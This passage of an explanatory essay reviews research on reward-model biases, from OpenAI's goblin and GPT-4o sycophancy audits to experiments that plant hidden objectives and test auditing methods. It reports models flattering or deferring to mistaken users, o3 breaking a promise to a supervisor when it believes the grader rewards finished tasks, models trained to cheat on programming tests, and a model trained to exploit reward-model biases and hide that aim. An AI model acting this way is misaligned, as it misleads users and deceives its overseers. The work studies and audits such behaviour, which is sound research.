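OpenAI then released the update, choosing the favourable numbers over the testers' misgivings. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even when the numbers look good.

### What outsiders could work out

Outsiders had much less evidence in both cases. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of the theories about the goblins that people posted on X in late April 2026, after the Codex instruction became public but before OpenAI explained it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that a couple of raters "must have been really into it" and that training had exaggerated their taste. Another person attributed the goblins to programmers' talk of "cursed" code, and a third proposed that they were a safe way for the model to think about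 reward hacking.

The post's author then tested five GPT models, asking each question ten times. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time when asked for a creature beginning with G. It usually gave "garden" when asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", though the older GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" eight times out of ten. None of GPT-5.5's ten answers to a question about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin. The author concluded that the results were evidence against human feedback as the cause and slightly favoured the explanation that coding personas bring out the habit.

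OpenAI's audit soon pointed to a reward after all. The experiment had little chance of finding one, because most of its prompts were for single words, while the habit was to put creatures into metaphors in longer answers. Ten tries were also very few. Even a model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its answers will produce none in ten tries about 6 per cent of the time, and the real rate was surely much lower. Arena had better data, because it could plot the creature words across its users' conversations with successive GPT models, which ran without the Codex instruction. The plot confirmed the habit was real but couldn't show what had caused it.

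Alexander's guess came closest, but it remains only half confirmed. OpenAI found a reward that favoured goblins, but it hasn't said that any rater favoured them. Outsiders can't check this or anything else in the audit because the reward signals, training answers and usage logs are all private, so they have to trust OpenAI's description of its own mistakes. OpenAI had reasons to publish both accounts, and a funny story about goblins is less damaging to it than a precise account of how it trained a model to encourage people in their delusions.

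Both diagnoses required access to the records, but the public evidence about what caused the harmless "goblin" habit is considerably stronger than the evidence about what caused GPT-4o's harmful sycophancy. OpenAI could sort training answers by whether they contained "goblin" and compare their scores. No single word identifies sycophancy, so the same audit of GPT-4o would have needed a judge to decide which answers flattered or misled the user, and that judge might have shared the bias.

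For the goblin audit, OpenAI had pairs of answers to the same task, one with the creature words and one without, and their scores under the Nerdy reward. For tasks with a known right answer, it could also have checked whether that reward gave higher scores to playful answers that were wrong.

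## Tests of whether biases of style and substance go together

A reward model that rewards lists or jokes may or may not also reward agreeing with a user who is wrong. The simplest way to find out is to measure both kinds of bias in the same reward models, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did with five models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to Skywork's V2 series and differ mainly in their base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B). The Allen Institute for AI made the fourth, also from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

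### Four biases in the same five models

To test for length bias, the researchers had a Llama model solve school maths problems many times. For each problem they picked a right solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then had the model pad the right one to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by padding should score the right solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one is padded.

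Only DeBERTa showed the traditional bias towards length. It chose the right solution 49.5 per cent of the time when that solution was short, no better than chance, and 83.7 per cent of the time when it was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on the four newer models. The Allen Institute's model, for example, chose the right solution 81.2 per cent of the time when it was short and 56.2 per cent when it was padded. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. Developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the resulting models sometimes rejected a right answer because it was long.

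That description fits padded maths solutions better than answers in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, all four newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer answers may have been better, but the same reward model can still penalize length in one kind of answer and reward it in another.

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. When only the right answer had this hedge, the reward models scored it above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They usually gave wrong answers lower scores for hedging too, even though doubt is appropriate there. On maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge 99.3 per cent of the time. The main exception was the Allen Institute's model, which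 on one set of general-knowledge questions scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge 62.6 per cent of the time.

The sycophancy test added a user's opinion to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12." Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without the opinion. When the user was wrong, the models ranked the user's answer above the correct one between 23.7 and 63.3 per cent of the time.

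The last test measured whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. A language model assigns high probability to text that resembles its own, so the researchers had ten models calculate the probability of 4,800 answers, adjusted for length. Because some answers are predictable to any model, they subtracted the median result of the other nine models from each model's result. The difference measured how much an answer resembled that model's writing in particular. They then correlated this measure with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The highest was 0.37, between the scores of the smallest Skywork model and resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B's writing. This resemblance accounts for roughly 14 per cent (0.37 squared) of the variation in how that reward model ranked answers.

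| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the right answer is padded (points) | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with wrong users | Average style sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | 23.1 | 23.7% | 0.09 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | 27.1 | 30.8% | 0.11 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | 30.6 | 43.1% | 0.12 |
| Allen Institute Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | 22.6 | 58.3% | 0.08 |
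| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 9.4 | 63.3% | 0.10 |

The style measure is the weakest of the four because it uses ordinary answers instead of counterfactual pairs. A capable language model may assign higher probability to good answers, so a reward model that scores good answers highly would appear to favour that model's style. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, and none favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 0.5B, as we would expect if the measure partly reflects quality. The reward models also showed no consistent preference for the style of their own base models. The smallest Skywork model even gave slightly lower scores to text typical of its base model, Qwen3 0.6B.

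The Skywork Llama model shows that a reward model can largely lose a bias of style while keeping a bias of substance. It scores very high on RM-Bench, so formatting and added detail seldom lead it to choose a wrong answer. But it favored mistaken users' views on almost a third of the questions it could answer.

### Why one repair worked for hedges but not for agreement

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from the reward models, with a method much like the one Anand and colleagues used on assistants' prose. They took the numbers that represent an answer just before the reward model scores it, and calculated the average difference between hedged answers and the same answers without the hedge. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is a direction, p, that points from plain answers to hedged ones. They call it a probe. To remove the bias, they subtracted the part of each answer's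 numbers, h, that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies in the hedged direction. The subtraction sets this value to zero for every answer, so that direction can no longer affect the score.

This worked well for hedges. The average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and general accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not change. The results for length varied by model. The loss from padding fell from 25.0 to 6.4 points in the Allen Institute's model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 in the Skywork Llama model.

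The method failed for agreement because it removed helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. On one benchmark, removing the direction cut the Skywork Qwen3 8B model's agreement with wrong users from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on questions the model could answer correctly. But on questions that the user could answer and the model could not, its agreement also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. The result was worse for the Allen Institute's model on maths questions, where agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent and helpful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent.

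The hedge in the test was always the same phrase and was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so removing it lost little. A user's opinion, however, is evidence about the answer, and using it helps a reward model that can't determine the answer itself. Separating deserved from undeserved agreement requires knowing whether the user is right.

Fein and colleagues give little evidence for classing style sensitivity, like agreement, as hard to remove. They report no attempt to remove it from the rewards. They did train a simple classifier to detect it in the models' internal numbers, and it scored between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed a single direction, the score fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it had for hedges. Style sensitivity might therefore be just as easy to remove as hedges.

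The paper doesn't report whether removing the length direction changes how often the model agrees with users who are wrong. That test would show whether the two biases depend on the same part of the model.

### A rough check across the five models

If biases of style and substance go together, the reward models most sensitive to style should also agree most often with users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it requires only their published figures. The table ranks each model from 1 (least biased) to 5 (most biased).

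| Reward model | Rank for style sensitivity | Rank for agreement with wrong users | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Allen Institute Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| DeBERTa | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 22. Spearman's formula for the rank correlation of n items is 1 minus six times this sum, divided by n(n² − 1):

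1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.1

A value of 1 would mean that the rankings match perfectly and −1 that they are reversed, so −0.1 indicates almost no relation.

Other measures of style give very different results. The penalty for hedging has a correlation of −0.6 with agreement, so models that penalized hedging more tended to agree less with users who were wrong. The size of the length effect, whether it favours or penalizes padding, has a correlation of +0.7 with agreement. Length alone would suggest that style predicts sycophancy quite well.

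Five models are too few to decide between these results. Of the 120 ways to order five items, 28 give a correlation of 0.7 or stronger in either direction, so chance alone would produce a result that strong 23 per cent of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

The models are also closely related. Three share a training method, and two share a base model. DeBERTa is so different from the rest that leaving it out changes the correlations from −0.6 to −0.2 and from +0.7 to +0.4. Its agreement rate may not even measure sycophancy. When users gave the right answer to questions it had answered correctly without help, it agreed with them only 60.2 per cent of the time, so adding any opinion seems to have made it less accurate. The style scores are so close that small errors could change the ranking. A good chance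 of detecting even a true correlation of 0.5 would require around 30 unrelated reward models.

### Why hedges are a special case

Unlike a bulleted list, a hedge can help readers judge whether an answer is right, if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and hedges in 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. In 100 answers, it hedges 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, so 60 per cent of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of its unhedged ones. If it hedged every answer, 20 per cent of the hedged answers would be wrong, the same as its overall error rate, and readers could not use the hedge to judge which answers were more likely to be wrong.

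The value of a hedge therefore depends on where it appears, and a reward model that favours confidence everywhere can discourage useful hedges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this bias using pairs of copies of RewardBench answers that differed only in an added confidence score, a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. Reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

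Leng and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model makes calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, however, the usual measure of calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons between the model before and after this training. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right.

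The calibration error fell because the model was also right more often. On school maths problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8 to 73.9 per cent while the calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was overconfident in every group, adding the two numbers gives its average stated confidence, which rose from 98.5 to 99.6 per cent. The same sum rose in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 points. So training probably made the model express more confidence, but only slightly, because it was already close to certain about almost everything.

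Another test by Fein and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate bias from information. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. A well-calibrated reward model should score higher-confidence labels highest mainly on questions it gets right. They then removed the directions associated with the labels, which took out mostly bias from one model and useful information from another. The correlation between the top-scoring label's confidence level and the model being right rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen3 8B model, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model.

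If reward models penalize doubt so heavily, it seems odd that assistants still add hedges like "your results may vary". The most likely explanation is that there are two kinds of hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" casts doubt on the answer that follows, and both studies tested this kind of doubt or confidence. A caveat like "every plant is different" doesn't cast doubt on the advice, so a reward model is less likely to penalize it. Example answers or written guidelines could then introduce stock caveats that training would do little to remove. This explanation also fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models somewhat favoured vague answers, since an answer can make very general claims confidently.

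This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested stock caveats. Anyone with a reward model could check it by scoring the same advice about a cactus in three versions: plain, with "I'm not entirely sure" at the start, and with "every plant is different" at the end. If the explanation is right, only the "I'm not entirely sure" version should score much lower than the plain one. An assistant trained on such scores would stop expressing doubts that could have warned the reader of a mistake, but would keep uninformative caveats.

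### When a change of style also changes substance

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests whether changing one bias changes another, which measuring them side by side can't show. The researchers trained a small Llama assistant with the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty settings, including one with no penalty.

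At the strongest setting of the length penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But two aspects of substance also changed. The assistant's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Neither changed in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. It may have raised confidence by discouraging hedges, which take up words. That wouldn't by itself explain the loss of accuracy, which didn't occur on multiple-choice questions. A third aspect of substance, sycophancy, showed no statistically significant change.

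The same paper does find a link between length and sycophancy in finished assistants. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people who described a personal conflict on Reddit, where other users judged them at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Telling someone they behaved badly may take more explaining. When the researchers separately asked for a plain verdict, the verdict had no reliable connection with length.

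AI judges can also favor style over substance when they combine several criteria into one verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges rate answers for style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall verdict. Across assistants, the average correlation with the overall score for four judges was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety.

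The near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, since a judge might form an overall impression first and then give style a matching mark, as Prolific's human participants seem to have done. To test the judges more directly, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the highest-scoring assistant. Changing an important fact in every answer cut its score by 13 per cent, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, since sarcasm spoils more of an answer than one wrong fact does, but 13 per cent is still a small loss for an important error in every answer.

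They also compared three assistants before and after preference training. In the clearest case, the score from the AI judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two changed in the same directions, though their scores from the judge rose less. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may weigh errors more heavily.

Style and substance can also change together when an assistant edits someone else's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after comments from an expert. They gave the first drafts and the comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed the essays more, and mostly in the same direction, even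 when told to correct only the grammar.

One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In what was supposed to be a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and deleted "perhaps", the student's only sign of doubt. The overall result is harder to interpret than this example, because Abdulhai and colleagues measured meaning with lists of numbers that also change somewhat when only the wording changes.

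In a second experiment, the researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an assistant. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, and those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more. Neither experiment examined a reward model, so we can't tell from them whether a reward caused the changes.

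### Models that do whatever the grader rewards

Biases of style and substance could also go together without any shared bias in the reward, if the assistant has learned to do whatever it believes will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for this behavior at several points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented documents about what its grader, the automated system that scores its answers, rewards.

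Some of these beliefs concerned harmless matters of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader. The researchers measured the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(odds of the behaviour if the grader rewards it) − ln(odds if the grader rewards the opposite)

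The average gap across three choices of style and 14 kinds of coding task grew during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

The researchers used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Early in training, it broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap, measured in log-odds, grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks changed little,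 while believing that it rewarded honesty made the model break its promise far less often.

The most direct link between style and substance is that a test of harmless coding style detected a change produced by training models to cheat on programming tests. Højmark and colleagues took models that other researchers had trained this way and measured how far they followed the grader in a neutral choice between two ways of building a list in code. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the difference in how often the model used the style was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

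Such a link would help explain how an assistant could pick up a verbal tic and a habit of flattery from unrelated rewards, such as the Nerdy signal and the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update. But the test works only because the researchers control what the model believes about its grader. Counting quotation marks in the model's code would not show whether it used them to please the grader, to please the user or because most programmers do.

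## Experiments that plant a bias and try to find it again

A diagnosis of a commercial assistant's tic is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what caused the tic. Even OpenAI had to infer what caused the goblins. Researchers therefore train a bias into a model on purpose and see whether a method, or a person who doesn't know what they planted, can find it. This is the best available test because the researchers know the right answer. A method that misses a planted bias deserves little trust on ChatGPT. Finding the bias is weaker evidence that the method works, since planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones.

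### A hundred pairs with lists

Planting a bias also shows how much biased data it takes to create one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 had scored. They removed every example containing the format they wanted to plant, either lists or bold type. Then they added a few pairs that differed only in that format and labelled the formatted answer as better. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 counterfactual pairs for each format. The table shows how often the model scored the formatted answer higher.

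| Planted pairs | Share of the data | Bold type wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each figure could be off by about 7 points through chance alone. So the first 100 pairs clearly created a preference for lists, but their apparent effect on bold type could be due to chance.

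The result is less alarming than the tiny percentages make it sound, because the researchers had removed all the other lists. The planted pairs were the only evidence about lists in the data, and all of them favoured lists. Ordinary preference data contains plenty of lists that lost. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, 39 per cent of the winning answers had a list, but so did 32 per cent of the losing ones. Adding a hundred pairs to data like that would change much less. The experiment is a better guide to rare features. So few answers mention goblins, for example, that a handful of pairs could decide how a reward model scores the word.

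The researchers then used their reward models to train assistants. A Llama 3 assistant wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the assistant learned from those pairs through direct preference optimization. The reward model trained with extra bold examples produced more bold type, as expected. But lists and bold type became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained without any planted pairs. That model had shown no clear preference for lists, scoring the list higher in 51 per cent of the test pairs.

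In a second experiment, the researchers started from a model that used less formatting and compared ways of training it. The formats became more common when the reward model kept scoring the assistant's newest answers than when it scored one fixed batch. One round with new answers to 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a fixed batch of 60,000.

### A habit that grew although the judge disliked it

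Lists may have spread under the neutral reward model because the answers containing them were better in other ways. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied this effect in *Alignment Tampering* by training a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI", relevant or not, and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers then trained the model on those rankings. The share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100.

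When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9 per cent of such pairs. A reward model can therefore be biased towards a verbal tic even when the judge that ranked its training data usually chose answers without it.

The habit of using the word "AI" grew even when the reward model didn't favour it. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers, the share containing "AI" still kept rising, because those answers were better. It stopped rising when they made answers with and without the word about equally good. Even a slight difference in quality raised the share from 11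 to 33 per cent.

The researchers themselves created the link between the word and quality, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces anything similar. But a weak link between lists and quality seems fairly likely, because careful answers may contain lists more often than careless ones.

### Fifty-two invented biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted something closer to a motive. They trained a Claude Haiku model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models favor chocolate in any recipe, numbers with a decimal place, and a country's population in brackets after its name, and they penalize health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that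 it was doing so.

The researchers left five of the biases out of this further training. The model had read about these five but was never rewarded for exploiting them, and it exploited them anyway. It seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, as well as the particular habits.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They found that preference training made the model exploit the five untrained biases more, while training it to imitate only high-scoring answers made it exploit them less. This may be because some of those answers left out one of the five biases where it would have applied.

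This experiment is the clearest case of a harmless tic and a harmful distortion sharing a source. The same aim that led the model to write unnecessary decimals also gave it a reason not to send a sick person to a doctor. However, the researchers had put both biases into the same set of documents. The model also learned what reward models like by reading those documents, while an ordinary assistant learns it from the scores. The experiment shows that a common source is possible, but not how often one arises without anyone planning it.

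Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data. Their methods included searching the data, trying to trick the model in conversation, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into separate features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a member of the public could, and it failed, so no team found the aim from odd outputs alone.

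The outputs were odd. When someone asked the replication about its hidden goal, its answer included "July has 31.0 days". A reader can tell that something is wrong with that sentence, but a bad batch of example answers could just as easily have caused it.

One failed team is weak evidence that access decided the outcome, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. Tests with AI investigators are easier to repeat. The investigator in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal features. It found the planted aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when many investigators pooled their findings. Searching the data and examining the features were key to its success. Anthropic had developed the investigator on this same task, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

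The replication was even harder to expose through conversation. Marks and colleagues had got their model to reveal information about its biases by having it complete a text about an assistant with strange habits. This worked in 11.4 per cent of attempts with their model and almost never with the replication. But inside the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active wherever the model added a needless decimal, quoted a population or recommended a film. Habits that look unrelated may therefore share a mechanism. The feature also responded to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, so it doesn't represent only the hidden aim, and nobody has tested whether it would have led an auditor to that aim.

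### Finding flattery but missing deference

A broader test suggests that biases of substance are harder to find than habits of style. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5 per cent of attempts. It reliably identified models that flattered the user, but succeeded in only 17 of 64 attempts with models that gave in to users who were wrong.

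Flattery shows up in almost any conversation, but deference appears only when the user makes a mistake. The investigator did better, succeeding 41 times out of 64, when it could read summaries of many longer conversations that another program had held with the model. But some models grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators who read accurate summaries of this mistook it for sycophancy.

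The most successful tool raised the overall rate to 58 per cent. In this tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text rather than as a conversation. The tool helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents. With models that had learned from example conversations and then received the strictest training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

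### Comparing word probabilities before and after training

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for a bias in the probabilities a model gives to words it may never write. Their method needs two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Both versions read the same ordinary web pages. At each point in the text, each version gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that the model then converts into the probability that the token comes next. The change in a token's logit is

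Δ = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning

The method then has three steps:

1. Take 1,000 texts and calculate Δ for every token at each of the first 30 positions, which makes 30,000 positions in all.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and rank the tokens by that count.

If training had no consistent effect, a token would get onto a list only by chance, which in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would happen 100 / 128,000, or 0.08 per cent, of the time. In the replication of the model with 52 biases, "chocolate" was on 12.5 per cent of the lists, about 160 times as many, though most of the web pages presumably had nothing to do with cooking. Various forms of "AI" came top, "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth, and "aluminum", "decimal" and "population" also ranked high. Very common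 words like "for" and "in" were on 7 or 8 per cent of the lists too, so an auditor has to separate the clues from a lot of noise.

Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. That is impressive for a method that doesn't question the model, but they already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it. They matched "Kotlin" to a bias against a particular feature of the language, which nobody could guess from the name alone, and "math" to a supposed preference for reassuring users that maths is hard. An auditor without the list would learn which subjects to ask about, but would still have to work out how the model treats them.

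The evidence that the method helps an auditor is stronger in a simpler case, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. An AI investigator identified the subject of the training more accurately with the ranked tokens than without them. The ranked tokens also helped it more than an earlier method based on the models' internal numbers, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text about cakes.

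Some of the failures come from the choice of texts. Colour words rose to the top only when the models read multilingual text, which revealed a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. "Odds" appeared when they read maths problems. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may not choose a text that reveals it.

The method can also find stylistic habits that nobody meant to plant. One model had learned to give clues to a secret word, "smile", without saying it. "Selfies" ranked high, as the researchers hoped, but so did a dash joined to "you" and a dash joined to "it", each of which appeared on more than half of the lists. The example conversations probably contained a lot of dashes. A version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model showed increases for "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

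A sentence pattern such as "not X but Y" would be harder to detect, because it consists of common words in a certain order, and a ranking of single tokens ignores order. Sycophancy has no distinctive vocabulary either. Most of these tests also involved one narrow round of fine-tuning. Full post-training changes far more at once, so one bias could easily go undetected.

### A procedure for diagnosing a tic

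Suppose an assistant often opens with a compliment. The experiments suggest five steps for finding out whether a reward caused this habit and whether the same reward also favours agreeing with mistaken users.

1. Measure the habit. Count the compliments in the assistant's answers and in human answers to similar questions, preferably from before ChatGPT. Anyone can do this.
2. Compare the assistant with its base model, and with copies from each stage of training if they exist. A language model can help by describing how two sets of answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found this about as good as a method using sparse autoencoders. Outsiders can take this step for Llama or OLMo, but not for ChatGPT or Claude.
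3. Build counterfactual pairs, with and without the compliment. Anyone can do this too.
4. Score the pairs with the reward model that trained the assistant. Outsiders can't do this for commercial assistants. They can use a public reward model, but the result is then about that model.
5. Test cases where the habit could affect substance, such as questions from users who have a fact wrong. Outsiders can test the assistant's answers this way, but not the reward behind them.

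Researchers who have no particular habit in mind can look for candidates in scored answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had a program propose reasons for the scores that a reward model gave to 50 pairs of answers. After counterfactual tests ruled out some of these reasons, six possible biases remained.

The fourth step needs a second measurement because of what happened with "AI". The developer should score the altered pairs and also ordinary answers that the model wrote before preference training. If adding the compliment raises the score in altered pairs, the reward favours compliments directly. If it doesn't, but ordinary answers with compliments score higher than those without, the compliment probably accompanies something else that the reward favours. If neither is true, the habit more likely comes from the example answers or the system prompt.

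Even a clear bonus for compliments in the altered pairs wouldn't prove that the raters liked them, because a reward model can learn a preference its judge doesn't have, as happened in the "AI" experiment. To find out whether the raters liked compliments, the developer would also have to show them the altered pairs.

For the fifth step, the most informative test varies style and substance together. Here are invented scores for four answers to the user who waters her cactus every day:

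| | No compliment | Compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her about root rot | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Approves of daily watering | 1.5 | 2.3 |

When neither answer includes a compliment, the warning scores 0.5 higher than the answer that agrees with the user, so this reward model doesn't favour agreement in itself. But a compliment adds 0.4 to the warning and 0.8 to the agreeing answer, so the agreeing answer with a compliment beats the warning without one by 0.3. If this happened across hundreds of questions, it would be good evidence that the biases towards compliments and agreement were connected. If the compliment added 0.4 to both answers, the effects would be separate, and the warning without a compliment would still win by 0.1. The test should also include users who are right, because otherwise a reward model that dislikes all agreement would look honest.

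An outsider could ask a commercial assistant the same questions and check whether it corrects users less often when it flatters them, but the result wouldn't show whether a single reward had produced both habits.

### How closely planted biases resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a bias after a model's normal training, with a short burst of data about one subject. Natural biases develop during the normal training, mixed with everything else the model learns. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this difference matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, in small OLMo and Gemma models. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method.

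In the most realistic version, the researchers changed part of OLMo's own preference data and repeated that stage of its training. Tools that read a model's internal numbers often had more trouble finding these quirks than quirks added afterwards. Quirks a model picked up by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to find. Developers do train new assistants on older assistants' answers, so some real tics may be hard to find for the same reason. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test Diff Mining, but its success with biases added afterwards may be a poor guide to how well it would find natural ones.

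Planting a bias can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no, for example about whether to buy a car. The models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Retraining them with direct preference optimization repaired much of the damage. One interpretability tool then found the hidden rule more easily in the models that had recovered most, so crude planting doesn't always make a bias easier to find. Crude planting can also add tics, as in another set of models, where one damaged version kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

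Natural tics should be easier to find than planted biases in one way, because no developer is known to have trained an assistant to conceal why it uses so many lists. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its aim, and the *AuditBench* models also learned not to confess. But natural tics are harder to identify as biases. An auditor who finds a model adding chocolate to salad dressing can tell it is a bias. A reward for confident answers may partly reward knowledge of the subject, so an auditor could find it and still not be sure that anything was wrong.

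## Attempts to remove the biases and what they show

Removing a reward model's biases is also a way to test what they depend on. If removing its preference for long, formatted answers also makes it less accurate at picking correct answers, style and substance were linked somehow in its scoring. RM-Bench suits this test well because its normal comparisons pair answers in the same style, so they measure accuracy on substance separately from the preference for style.

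### Changing how much each pair counts

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues kept the same preference pairs but changed how much each one counted. They first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model in the ordinary way on 74,508 pairs from Skywork's older data. The method, which they call patterning, then has five steps:

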